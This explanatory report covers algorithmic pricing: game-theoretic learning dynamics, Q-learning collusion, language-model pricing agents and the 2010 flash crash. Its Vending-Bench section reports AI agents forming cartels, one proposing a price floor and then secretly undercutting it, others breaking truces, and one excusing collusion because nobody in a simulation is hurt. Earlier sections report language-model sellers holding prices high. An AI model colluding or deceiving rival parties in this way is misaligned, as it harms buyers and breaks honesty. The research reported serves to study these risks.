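When the players adjust in separate rounds, the product shrinks a little each time and they spiral slowly outwards. In the example, A's first adjustment lowers the product of A's own three probabilities from 0.0370 to 0.0367. Gradually forgetting old rounds has the opposite effect and can bring the players to the equilibrium.

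The circling does not show up in long-run averages. Each player's average use of each move approaches a third, and each player's regret (how much more the best single move would have earned per round) shrinks towards zero. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that both players had reached the equilibrium. Similarly, a market's monthly average price can stay level while the daily price keeps cycling.

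The learners do converge if the game has only one equilibrium and each player always makes the same move in it. This exception matters for pricing because some markets have such an equilibrium and others don't.

### How often does learning fail to converge?

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) simulated games in which two players could each choose from 50 moves, with payoffs drawn at random. The players gradually shifted towards moves that had done well. In some games their behaviour settled, in others it repeated a cycle, and in others it was chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point led to very different paths. Payoffs in the chaotic games went through quiet periods and sudden bursts of change, much like prices in financial markets.

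Longer memories made it harder for learning to settle. Learning was most stable when both players had short memories and one's gain was nearly the other's loss, and least stable when both had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated.

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) examined how many random games contain a best-response cycle, in which each player keeps making the best reply to the other's last move and they eventually return to where they began. With ten moves per player and strongly opposed payoffs (a correlation of −0.7), 97.3 percent of games had at least one such cycle. With 30 moves per player and uncorrelated payoffs, 84 percent had at least one, and 36 percent had no pair of moves where neither player could gain by changing only their own move.

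To test whether learners fall into these cycles, Pangallo and colleagues ran six learning methods on 1,000 random games with 20 moves, from 100 starting points each. They scored each game by the share of its moves that belonged to cycles instead of resting points. For every method, the score explained more than three quarters of the variation in how often learning failed to settle. Looking a step ahead did not remove the problem, since one of the methods had each player predict the other's next move and respond to it.

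The two studies seem to disagree about competition. Pangallo and colleagues found that it made learning less stable, while Galla and Farmer found that it made learning more stable when the learners had short memories. The difference probably comes from the learners' settings. Those in the Pangallo study reacted much more sharply to small differences in payoff, so they tended to go for single moves instead of settling on a mixture of moves.

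*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaotic learning even in small games where each player has only two moves, although the dynamics are simpler than in large games.

The order of moves can also matter. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, studied players who always make their best response to the others' moves. Players who took turns in a fixed order reached an equilibrium where each player sticks to one move in almost no large games, while players who moved in random order reached one in almost all large games that had one. Taking turns steadied the Cournot firms described earlier, but that result depended on the structure of their market.

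These percentages come from games with random payoffs. Real payoffs aren't random, so the percentages don't estimate the chance that a real market will cycle. For example, a shop that charges $29.95 earns about as much as one that charges $30. In many markets, a higher price from a rival also makes a higher price more profitable for the shop. Economists call games with this property supermodular, and Pangallo and colleagues note that they have no best-response cycles. Price competition with linear demand is supermodular. The price wars in earlier sections arose in markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which lack this property.

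### When the rules stop changing but prices don't

In *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, Kephart and Tesauro (2000) found an early sign that competing Q-learners could reach outcomes a single learner would not. Their two sellers sometimes reached an asymmetric "pseudo-convergent" outcome, in which the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and the value given by the update rule, stayed small but never disappeared.

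Many later experiments use a practical test from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). A simulation counts as converged when neither algorithm has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. Wang and Ye use a version that also counts any run that reaches a billion periods as converged.

The pricing rules stop changing partly because the algorithms are designed to experiment less over time. They have to try random prices to learn, but with Wang and Ye's settings, the chance of a random price falls to about 37 percent after 250,000 periods, 2 percent after a million and 0.03 percent after two million.

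A shop would also need years to get through this many periods. Amazon reportedly changed the average product's price every ten minutes in 2018 (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*). At that pace, the 100,000 unchanged periods alone would take almost two years, and a million periods would take 19. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator instead, but Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which collusion learned that way broke down in a different market.

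Prices may keep changing even after the algorithms' pricing rules have stopped changing. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices, as the firms do in Maskin and Tirole's model. When there were few possible prices, the algorithms could learn to hold a constant price above the competitive level. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly ended up in asymmetric price cycles, again with prices above the competitive level.

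One possible reason is that smaller price steps make undercutting more profitable. In Maskin and Tirole's example, a firm earns $8 if it undercuts a rival's $3 price by a dollar, but $8.99 if it can undercut by ten cents. A finer grid also gives the algorithm more to learn. An algorithm that remembers only its rival's price needs 49 estimates if there are seven prices, but 3,721 if prices run from $0 to $6 in ten-cent steps. Klein's result could reflect either effect.

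Siegieda (2026) repeated Klein's experiment with algorithms that remembered different numbers of periods, then used a clustering method to group the runs by how prices behaved at the end. Some runs settled on the monopoly price and some on other constant prices. The rest ended in incomplete Edgeworth cycles whose average price was also above the competitive level. Average prices alone would not have shown the difference between the constant prices and the cycles.

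Wang and Ye use a more exact method, from Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, to identify what prices do after learning stops. Once both sellers' rules are fixed and demand is steady, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair. With 11 prices per seller there are 121 pairs, so within 121 periods the sellers must return to an earlier pair, and from then on they repeat the same loop. If the loop contains only one pair, prices stay constant.

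When demand changes at random, the same pair of prices can lead to different next pairs. For this case, Wang and Ye define a price cycle as an absorbing set of states, meaning that prices never leave it once they enter and keep returning to every state in it. They can calculate the long-run average price and profit from the share of time spent in each state. The definition covers both a steady price and a wide sawtooth.

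Their results also show that equilibrium theory can be a poor predictor of what algorithms learn. In theory, colluding firms should profit from knowing current demand if they are patient, and may lose from it if they are impatient. In 1,000 simulations for each setting, Q-learning algorithms showed the opposite pattern.

### Demand, feedback and step size

Bichler and colleagues note that there is no general theory of which markets learning algorithms can settle in. But researchers have now proved that they can settle in some kinds of price competition, depending on how customers choose between sellers, what each algorithm observes, and how far it moves its price at a time.

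*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* covers bandit algorithms, which observe only the profit from the price they charged. The main theorem applies to "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another's. If symmetric sellers all use such algorithms and choose from a fixed list of prices, they end up at or next to the equilibrium price. The proof covers linear demand and markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. It still holds if profits are noisy or sellers join at different times.

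The two shops from the section on stability show why this happens. Each shop's best response is to charge $22.50 plus a quarter of its rival's price. Suppose prices can range from $10 to $60. Whatever the rival charges, $25 earns more than any lower price, and $37.50 earns more than any higher one. Both algorithms therefore almost stop using prices below $25 or above $37.50. The range then narrows for the same reason to between $28.75 and about $31.88, then to between $29.69 and $30.47, and so on towards $30.

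When every customer buys from the cheapest seller, the algorithms drop the highest price first, because it always earns less than a suitable mixture of lower prices. They then drop the next highest for the same reason, and so on until prices settle just above cost and the sellers make almost no profit.

The assumption about customers is essential. In the earlier example of two shops with captive customers, every whole-dollar price from $20 to $100 is a best response to some other price in that range, so the process removes only prices below $20. The theorem then implies only that prices will stay between $20 and $100, where they could cycle forever.

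The study also tested algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover. Pairs of sellers competed for 250,000 rounds in five markets, with 21 possible prices and ten runs per market. Nearly all the algorithms ended close to the equilibrium price, including in markets with logit demand, a standard model of customers choosing between differentiated products. The exception was upper confidence bound, or UCB, which favours prices that might still prove very profitable. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed high, but the results varied a lot between runs. The effect mostly disappeared when UCB faced a different algorithm, and was much weaker with more than three sellers.

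These experiments matter because the proof applies to few algorithms that a shop would use. The mean-based version of Exp3, a well-known bandit algorithm, explores for too long to be practical. The faster version used in most of the experiments isn't mean-based.

An algorithm's observations also affect what it can learn. The bandit algorithms don't remember past prices, so they learn which price to charge, while Klein's Q-learning algorithms learn how to respond to each of a rival's prices. Only an algorithm with some memory of prices can learn to undercut a rival at $30 and jump back up when the rival reaches $20. The bandit results therefore don't contradict Klein's cycles, and they are weak evidence about commercial repricers, most of which react to rivals' prices.

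Other algorithms observe how much profit would change if they raised the price slightly, and move the price in the direction that increases profit. In *No-regret Learning in Price Competitions under Consumer Reference Effects*, Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang (2020) analysed two firms that do this when demand is linear and also depends on the price customers expect from past experience. They proved that prices reach the equilibrium if each firm's steps shrink towards zero, but not too fast, and each firm's demand responds strongly enough to its own price.

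In the paper's example, the equilibrium prices are 1.41 and 1.28, and both firms start at 1. With a step size of 1/t in period t, prices settle within about 20 periods. With a step size of 0.1/t², the steps shrink so fast that prices stall at 1.21 and 1.18, although both firms would earn more by charging more.

The drawback of shrinking steps is that the algorithm gradually stops responding to new conditions. Suppose the two shops above use steps of 1/t, and their costs change after 10,000 rounds. If this leaves both prices wrong by the same amount, the shops need about 2,600 more rounds to correct half the error.

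Constant steps avoid this, and Golrezaei and colleagues show that well-chosen ones make prices settle even faster. But when both firms in their example use a constant step of 0.6, prices oscillate. One firm changes its price by 2.4 times its pricing error and the other by 3.6 times, so both would overshoot even if their rival's price never changed. When each firm divides its step by its customers' price sensitivity, both change their prices by 1.2 times the error, and prices settle.

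A step size that lets one seller's price settle can also be too large when two sellers use it. Suppose each of the two shops adjusts its price every round by 0.45 times the slope of its profit, which is 90 − 4p₁ + p₂, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. If the rival holds its price at $30, a price that starts $1 too high is $0.80 too low after one round and $0.64 too high after two, and the error keeps shrinking toward zero. If both shops use the rule, and one starts $1 too high and the other $1 too low, each error changes sign and grows by a quarter every round. Testing the algorithm against a fixed price would not reveal this instability.

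## Do language-model pricing agents calm price wars or start new ones?

Self-learning algorithms could need years of practice in a shop to finish learning, while a language model can start at once from written instructions and a short price history. Seller Snap, Feedvisor and Aura already offer AI modes that replace the seller's own rules, and Amazon's Seller Assistant can change prices once the seller approves, according to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*.

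The best evidence so far comes from small simulated markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let language models set the prices themselves.

### How long ordinary learners take

Their main market has two sellers of the same product, which costs each of them €2.00 a unit. They choose from 21 prices between €2.00 and €7.20, in steps of 26 cents. In each period, customers buy 1,000 units from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. Nobody pays more than €7.20. (These are the prices the language models saw. The paper reports them divided by 20.)

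A seller gains by undercutting its rival until prices are near cost. If both sellers charge €2.78, three steps above cost, each earns a three-step margin on half the sales. A seller that drops its price by one step earns more, because it gets a two-step margin on all the sales. At €2.52, a seller earns the same whether it undercuts or matches its rival. The competitive prices for two sellers are therefore €2.00, €2.26 and €2.52.

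To see how ordinary software behaves here, the researchers paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, including with copies of themselves. Each pair played ten runs of ten million periods. Exp3, UCB and a form of regret matching are bandit algorithms, which learn only from their own profits. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, adjusts its prices to increase total profit over time. Follow-the-regularised-leader, full-information regret matching and weighted fictitious play use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

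Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. When two copies of UCB were paired, prices stayed near the ceiling, much as they did in the bandit experiments described earlier.

When both algorithms in a pair calculated what other prices would have earned, the pair settled within 10,000 periods. The median was 50,000 periods when only one did and 600,000 when neither did, and some pairs in that last group needed several million. At one price change every ten minutes, 10,000 periods is about ten weeks, 50,000 is almost a year, and 600,000 is more than 11 years.

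### Two ways to put a language model in charge

Most of the experiments used one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash. What varied was the information it received and the form of its answer.

The "raw-history" agent sets one price every period. It receives data on up to 100 past periods, listed one by one and including its rival's prices, and keeps a notepad that it rewrites each time. It is instructed to pursue long-run profit. The "summary" agent decides only once every 25 or 50 periods, which makes it much cheaper to run. It receives a table of its own sales and profits at each price, without the rival's prices, and returns a probability for each of the 21 prices. Software then draws its prices from those probabilities until the next decision.

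Two summary agents soon competed their prices down, and buyers kept 95 percent of the €5.20 gap between production cost and the most they would pay, which corresponds to an average price of about €2.26. Two raw-history agents held prices so high that buyers kept only 15 percent, which corresponds to an average price of about €6.42. The low-price result comes from ten runs of 2,000 periods for each version of the summary agent, and the high-price result comes from five runs of 300 periods.

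The researchers then changed one feature of the raw-history agent at a time, in a market where customers see the two products as slightly different. Asking the agent for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did replacing the history with a summary. The complete summary design left 13 percent of the excess. Each figure averages five runs that varied widely, so the ranking of the effects is more reliable than their sizes.

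The agents' notes fit this result. The raw-history agent wrote about its rival in terms such as avoiding a price war in 94 percent of its notes, while the summary agent did so in only 34 percent and mostly wrote about which prices had sold. A model's notes may not reveal how it chose a price, but a short formula that does not represent the rival could reproduce much of the summary agent's behaviour. The formula mostly repeats recent prices, favours those that earned well, and rarely picks a much higher one.

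A seller could profit from using either design against slower-learning software. Over 2,000 periods, the summary agent earned 71 to 72 percent of all profit against Exp3, bandit regret matching, PPO and UCB, with ten runs against each. It did so mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. The raw-history agent earned 63 percent in a single run against Exp3. But coin betting, a fast learner that uses the rival's price, stayed just below the agent's high price and earned 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about €3.80.

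In one run, prices spiraled upward when the raw-history agent faced a simple rule that raises its price one step after a period with sales and lowers it one step after a period without any. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price. A tie gives both sellers some customers, so the rule kept raising its price, the agent kept matching it, and both reached the price ceiling in period 21. If the agent had undercut the rule, the rule would have lowered its price, and a price war could have followed.

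### Anchor and harvest

Competing shops are unlikely to set up their language models the same way. When Bichler and colleagues mixed agent designs, they often saw a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest. One agent, the anchor, keeps its price high, while another charges less and harvests most of the sales. The anchor may also cut its price briefly to win customers back, then return to its high price.

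The clearest cases paired a raw-history agent with an agent that gave probabilities from a summary but updated them every period. When each could see the other's price, they reached the top of the price range after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged €7.20, even after its rival undercut it. The rival matched that price two thirds of the time and went one step lower the rest of the time, taking every sale when it did. This gave it 66 percent of the profit.

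When the second agent could not see its rival's price, it could no longer set its own exactly one step lower. It learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and it followed the raw-history agent's price up and down. Prices now cycled, as the raw-history agent repeatedly undercut its rival and then raised its price again.

The table shows six such markets. "Single-price" means the second agent set one price per period, as the raw-history agent did, but worked from a summary. Each row covers one run of 300 periods and reports prices and profits from the last 100.

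| Rival of the raw-history agent | Could the rival see its price? | Average market price | Division of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from a summary | Yes | €7.12 | Rival earned 66% |
| Probabilities from a summary | No | about €5.20 | Rival earned 71% |
| Single-price, from a summary | Yes | about €5.60 | Rival earned 86% |
| Single-price, from a summary | No | about €5.00 | Raw-history agent earned 75% |
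| Single-price, both agents GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning | Yes | about €7.20 | Equal |
| Single-price, both agents GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning | Yes | about €6.80 | Raw-history agent earned 96% |

High prices appear in all six rows, so they probably don't depend on one unusual run. Which agent profits is far less certain, because that changed with the model and with what each agent could see, and repeating any row might reverse the result.

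Larger groups gave mixed results, again from one run each. Three raw-history agents repeatedly competed the price down towards cost and then reset it, and their prices averaged about €5.20 at the end. Four of them did much the same early on, but all kept their prices at the ceiling from period 74. Markets with three agents of different designs ended at or near competitive prices.

### When people and models write the rules

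A language model can also write a repricing rule and leave it to run, which is closer to how most online sellers use software. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann, Potarca and Werner built a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers and had people and language models use it.

The user chooses a starting price from 2 to 10 points, one instruction to follow after a win and another to follow after a loss. An instruction can keep the price, fix it at some level, or set it a chosen amount away from the user's own price or the rival's. Another setting determines what happens if the new price falls outside the permitted range. These options give 67,068 algorithms. Two algorithms then take turns changing their prices for 50 rounds, competing for one sale a round. A random draw settles ties, and production costs nothing.

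Nobody can change an algorithm during a game, so a pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither owner could have earned more by submitting a different one. The researchers checked every pair by computer and found that any constant price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium. To hold the price at 10, both sellers keep their price after a win and match the rival after a loss. A seller that cuts to 9 earns 9 points in that round instead of an average of 5. Its rival then matches it, and both average 4.5 for the rest of the game. After more than eight of these rounds, the seller has lost more than it gained from the cut. It can't save the cut for the final rounds, because the rules can't depend on the round number.

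Prices cycle in only 20 of the equilibrium pairs, while 627 hold a constant price above the minimum. In a cycling pair, one seller always raises the price again and the other benefits. The seller that raises the price averages 1.95 points a round to its rival's 3.17 in one version, and 2.2 to 2.7 in another. The more obvious design, in which both sellers undercut and whichever reaches the minimum raises its price again, is not an equilibrium, although neither seller could gain much by changing strategy.

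The 966 people in the results played five games in fixed pairs and could revise their algorithms after each game. The researchers gave some participants a dashboard with a chatbot they could consult, and others a dashboard with a warning that price wars hurt profits. The table's last column covers tit-for-tat algorithms, which respond to a lost sale by matching the rival's price.

| Help on the dashboard | Average market price | Share of tit-for-tat algorithms |
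|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| Chatbot | 3.52 | 6.5% |
| Warning | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made algorithms | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat, with advice to start at 10 | 5.28 | 40.0% |

The chatbot made no significant difference, with or without the warning. The one-click option raised prices most, partly because both sellers in a pair had it. When the researchers replayed algorithms from the first game against opponents who had received no help, the option raised prices by 0.63 points, about a third of its full effect.

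People rarely built a price-cycling algorithm themselves, but when the menu included one, 30.2 percent of the algorithms were of this type. The researchers suggest that price cycles on real marketplaces may exist only because repricing companies promote them.

Language models then replaced the people, with the same basic dashboard and an instruction to maximise their own average profit. Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, reached lower prices than people did. Two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, reached high prices with their reasoning modes on, and GLM-5's prices were higher than those of any group of people. Reasoning models mostly chose tit-for-tat with a high starting price, while the others undercut more.

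Prices also depended on the opponent. Across 75 pairs covering every combination of the models and modes, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the average for people without help. Among the 15 pairs in which both models reasoned, it was 5.20, about the same as for people with the one-click option. A reasoning model can offer to keep prices high, but it can't keep them there if its rival continues to undercut it.

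### A calm market can be an expensive one

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had already found, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, that language-model sellers can hold prices above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues based their raw-history agent on the design of those sellers. Such agents may well prevent a price war, but they do so by keeping prices high, which leaves buyers worse off than if the war continued.

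In the two cases with an agent that gave probabilities, buyers paid €7.12 a unit when both agents could see each other's prices and the market was almost perfectly steady, but about €5.20 when one agent couldn't and prices kept cycling. Buyers would have paid far less still with two summary agents, whose prices were also steady. Judged by volatility alone, the best and worst outcomes for buyers would therefore look similar.

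Average prices aren't enough either, because they can hide a cycle, as they did with the Q-learning sellers. Bichler and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators examine the price of each transaction over time.

Greater capability can raise or lower prices. Reasoning helped models keep prices high in the dashboard experiment, where each had to commit to a rule for 50 rounds. In the GPT-5.6 Terra markets, where agents could revise their decisions every period, reasoning lowered the price slightly and let one agent take nearly all the profit. That comparison rests on only one run per setting. Still, the difference makes sense, because an agent that can foresee the benefit of a high price can also find ways to exploit a rival that maintains it.

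Differences between sellers may also bring high prices down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that similar language-model agents priced 22 percent above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10 percent when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7 percent when they had different data. Adding more language models or a Q-learning rival also lowered prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because one led and the other followed.

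### Shops that can make deals

The agents in these experiments could influence each other only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates how AI agents run businesses, agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can also email each other. They can therefore openly agree to fix prices and then break the agreement.

In a vending test, the same language-model agents ended price wars and restarted them. In one game, where each agent bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for its rivals to agree, and then charged $2.14, as Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

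Models vary widely in how readily they form cartels, and this doesn't track how well they run a business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.8 in the Arena but formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games between the newest models without colluding.

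These models may behave differently with real customers, because Fable 5 sometimes justified its conduct by noting that nobody in a simulation gets hurt. This uncertainty is one reason Andon Labs began to give agents real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm (AI Engineer, 2026). In its latest test, three models ran 15 online businesses for 77 hours and lost money on all of them, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The businesses sold different things, from translations to funeral programmes, so they had little opportunity for a price war with each other.

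### How far the laboratory markets carry

The comparisons within each experiment probably apply to real markets better than the price levels do. If seeing a rival's prices makes it easier for two agents to keep prices high, that is likely to matter on a real marketplace too, because sellers there can usually see each other's prices. But prices may not rise as far, because real sellers run out of stock, have different costs and sell many products, and their customers don't all take the cheapest offer.

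The runs were also short. At one price change every ten minutes, 300 periods last about two days, and agents that avoid a price war for two days may not avoid one for a month. The evidence on larger groups conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that high prices broke down with more sellers, but four of Bichler's agents kept prices at the ceiling.

Both main experiments gave the agents a maximum price, so neither could produce a runaway like the fly book's. A language model setting prices directly would presumably recognise that $2 million is absurd for a biology book and stop following its rival, but a repricing rule that the same model had written earlier would keep multiplying its rival's price.

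## How do trading algorithms produce a flash crash?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. Retail repricers react to other sellers' prices, but trading programs can also react to trading volume. On 6 May 2010, a large seller in the US futures market used a program that reacted only to volume. Prices across the American stock market fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

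The fall began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that trades only on the Chicago exchange CME. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so a contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall, and its price usually moves just before share prices do.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

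On 1 October 2010, two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their joint report on the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

Traders were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price further than usual.

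| New York time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders and others buy what it sells; the high-frequency traders build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders reduce their holdings by about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls by about 3 percent |
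| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | CME pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often but rarely hold much for long. In this market they seldom let their combined holding exceed three or four thousand contracts, so they could buy the first few thousand from the fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, but not all 75,000.

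The company wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. Its program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For a similar sale earlier, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

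### How trading volume fed on itself

It makes sense for a large seller to tie its sales to trading volume, because a busy market can usually absorb more. The rule fails when buyers don't want to keep the contracts. If a high-frequency trader buys a contract from the program and sells it to another high-frequency trader a second later, the volume doubles, but neither trader intends to hold the contract. The program then sells 9 percent of the larger figure. The regulators called this rapid passing of contracts between high-frequency traders a "hot-potato" effect.

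To estimate the strength of this loop, suppose other people trade 15,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands h times before reaching someone who keeps it. Total volume in a minute is then 15,000 plus h times the program's sales, and the program sells 9 percent of that total in the next minute. Each extra contract it sells in one minute therefore leads it to sell 0.09h more in the next. This number, the loop gain, exceeds one if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times.

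The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute.

| Minute | h = 3 (gain 0.27) | h = 8 (gain 0.72) | h = 15 (gain 1.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 1,715 | 2,322 | 3,173 |
| 3 | 1,813 | 3,022 | 5,633 |
| 4 | 1,839 | 3,526 | 8,954 |
| 5 | 1,847 | 3,889 | 13,438 |
| 6 | 1,849 | 4,150 | 19,492 |

With three trades per contract, selling soon levels off and the sale takes about 41 minutes. With eight, the gain is below one, but the loop still more than triples total volume, and the sale takes about 18 minutes. With 15, selling keeps accelerating and the sale ends in the seventh minute.

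The middle case, in which volume levels off at about 53,600 contracts a minute, resembles what happened. E-mini volume rose from about 15,000 contracts a minute between 2:30 and 2:35 to about 55,000 between 2:45 and 2:50, according to CME Group figures. The comparison shows that a volume-tracking program can speed up dangerously without a loop gain above one, although it doesn't show that each contract changed hands eight times, since many other people were also selling.

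A price limit would have weakened the loop by stopping the program from selling once the price fell too far. A cap on the number of contracts sold per minute would also have weakened it.

By the final drop, the main problem was a lack of buyers. Volume tracking can't explain this drop, because the price fell the last 1.7 percent in only 15 seconds, too short for a program that measures volume over a whole minute to speed up much. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders were left, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. If the program was selling even 2,500 contracts a minute, about 5 percent of the average volume over the previous few minutes, it alone could have used up those orders in 25 seconds unless someone added more.

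### How the fall spread to individual shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from Chicago to the stock exchanges. As the E-mini became cheap, they bought it and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY fell by more than 6 percent.

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45, just as the E-mini was about to recover. Many firms' trading systems were built to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. When many firms paused at once, few buyers were left, and the remaining sell orders pushed prices down further. The fall also triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. Some firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling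 there.

Market makers on the stock exchanges had to keep posting prices even when they didn't want to trade. They complied by posting "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny or to sell at as much as $100,000 that nobody expected to be used. When other offers disappeared, some orders were filled at these prices. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, quote an account in which shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

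Such prices were rare. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 percent of the shares traded were sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price.

### Did the five-second pause end the crash?

During CME's automatic pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned. CME Group (2010) also credited the pause with starting the recovery, though CME had designed the system and had an interest in its success.

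The timing is good evidence that the halt ended the fall, since the price had been dropping for several minutes and reversed almost immediately after the halt. A halt would also interrupt the loop, because traders can't pass contracts to one another while trading is stopped.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They examined every order in the E-mini and in SPY on the Nasdaq exchange, to the millisecond. Normally, orders on Nasdaq shifted seven or eight milliseconds after the E-mini price changed in Chicago. This link held throughout the fall, vanished after the pause, and returned at about 2:55. For about three minutes, SPY cost noticeably more than the equivalent E-minis, so arbitrageurs should have been able to profit easily. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that these traders had reached their position limits, because they had been buying E-minis and selling shares throughout the fall.

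They also found that reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could tell which prices were out of date. But Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

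### What each group of traders did

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each account. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Accounts that traded back and forth all day while holding only small positions were classed as intermediaries. The 16 busiest of these were the high-frequency traders, and the rest were market makers. Accounts were classed as fundamental buyers or sellers if they ended the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15 percent of what they had traded, and as small traders if they traded fewer than 10 contracts in a day. The remaining accounts were "opportunistic" traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs.

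| Group | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The high-frequency traders' share of trading fell, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded about 77 percent more contracts than on an average day that week. Their trading provided little lasting support because their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. The market makers' combined holdings never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, probably while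 selling shares.

On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders were positive-feedback traders over a second or two, meaning that they bought after prices rose and sold after they fell. Market makers traded against the price movement. When the price rose by one tick (the smallest possible step) in a second, high-frequency traders bought a net total of about 32 contracts in that second and another 17 in the next, while market makers sold about 14 in the first second. Both groups did the reverse when the price fell. After about ten seconds, high-frequency traders also traded against the movement. These are averages, and prices accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in high-frequency traders' second-by-second trading.

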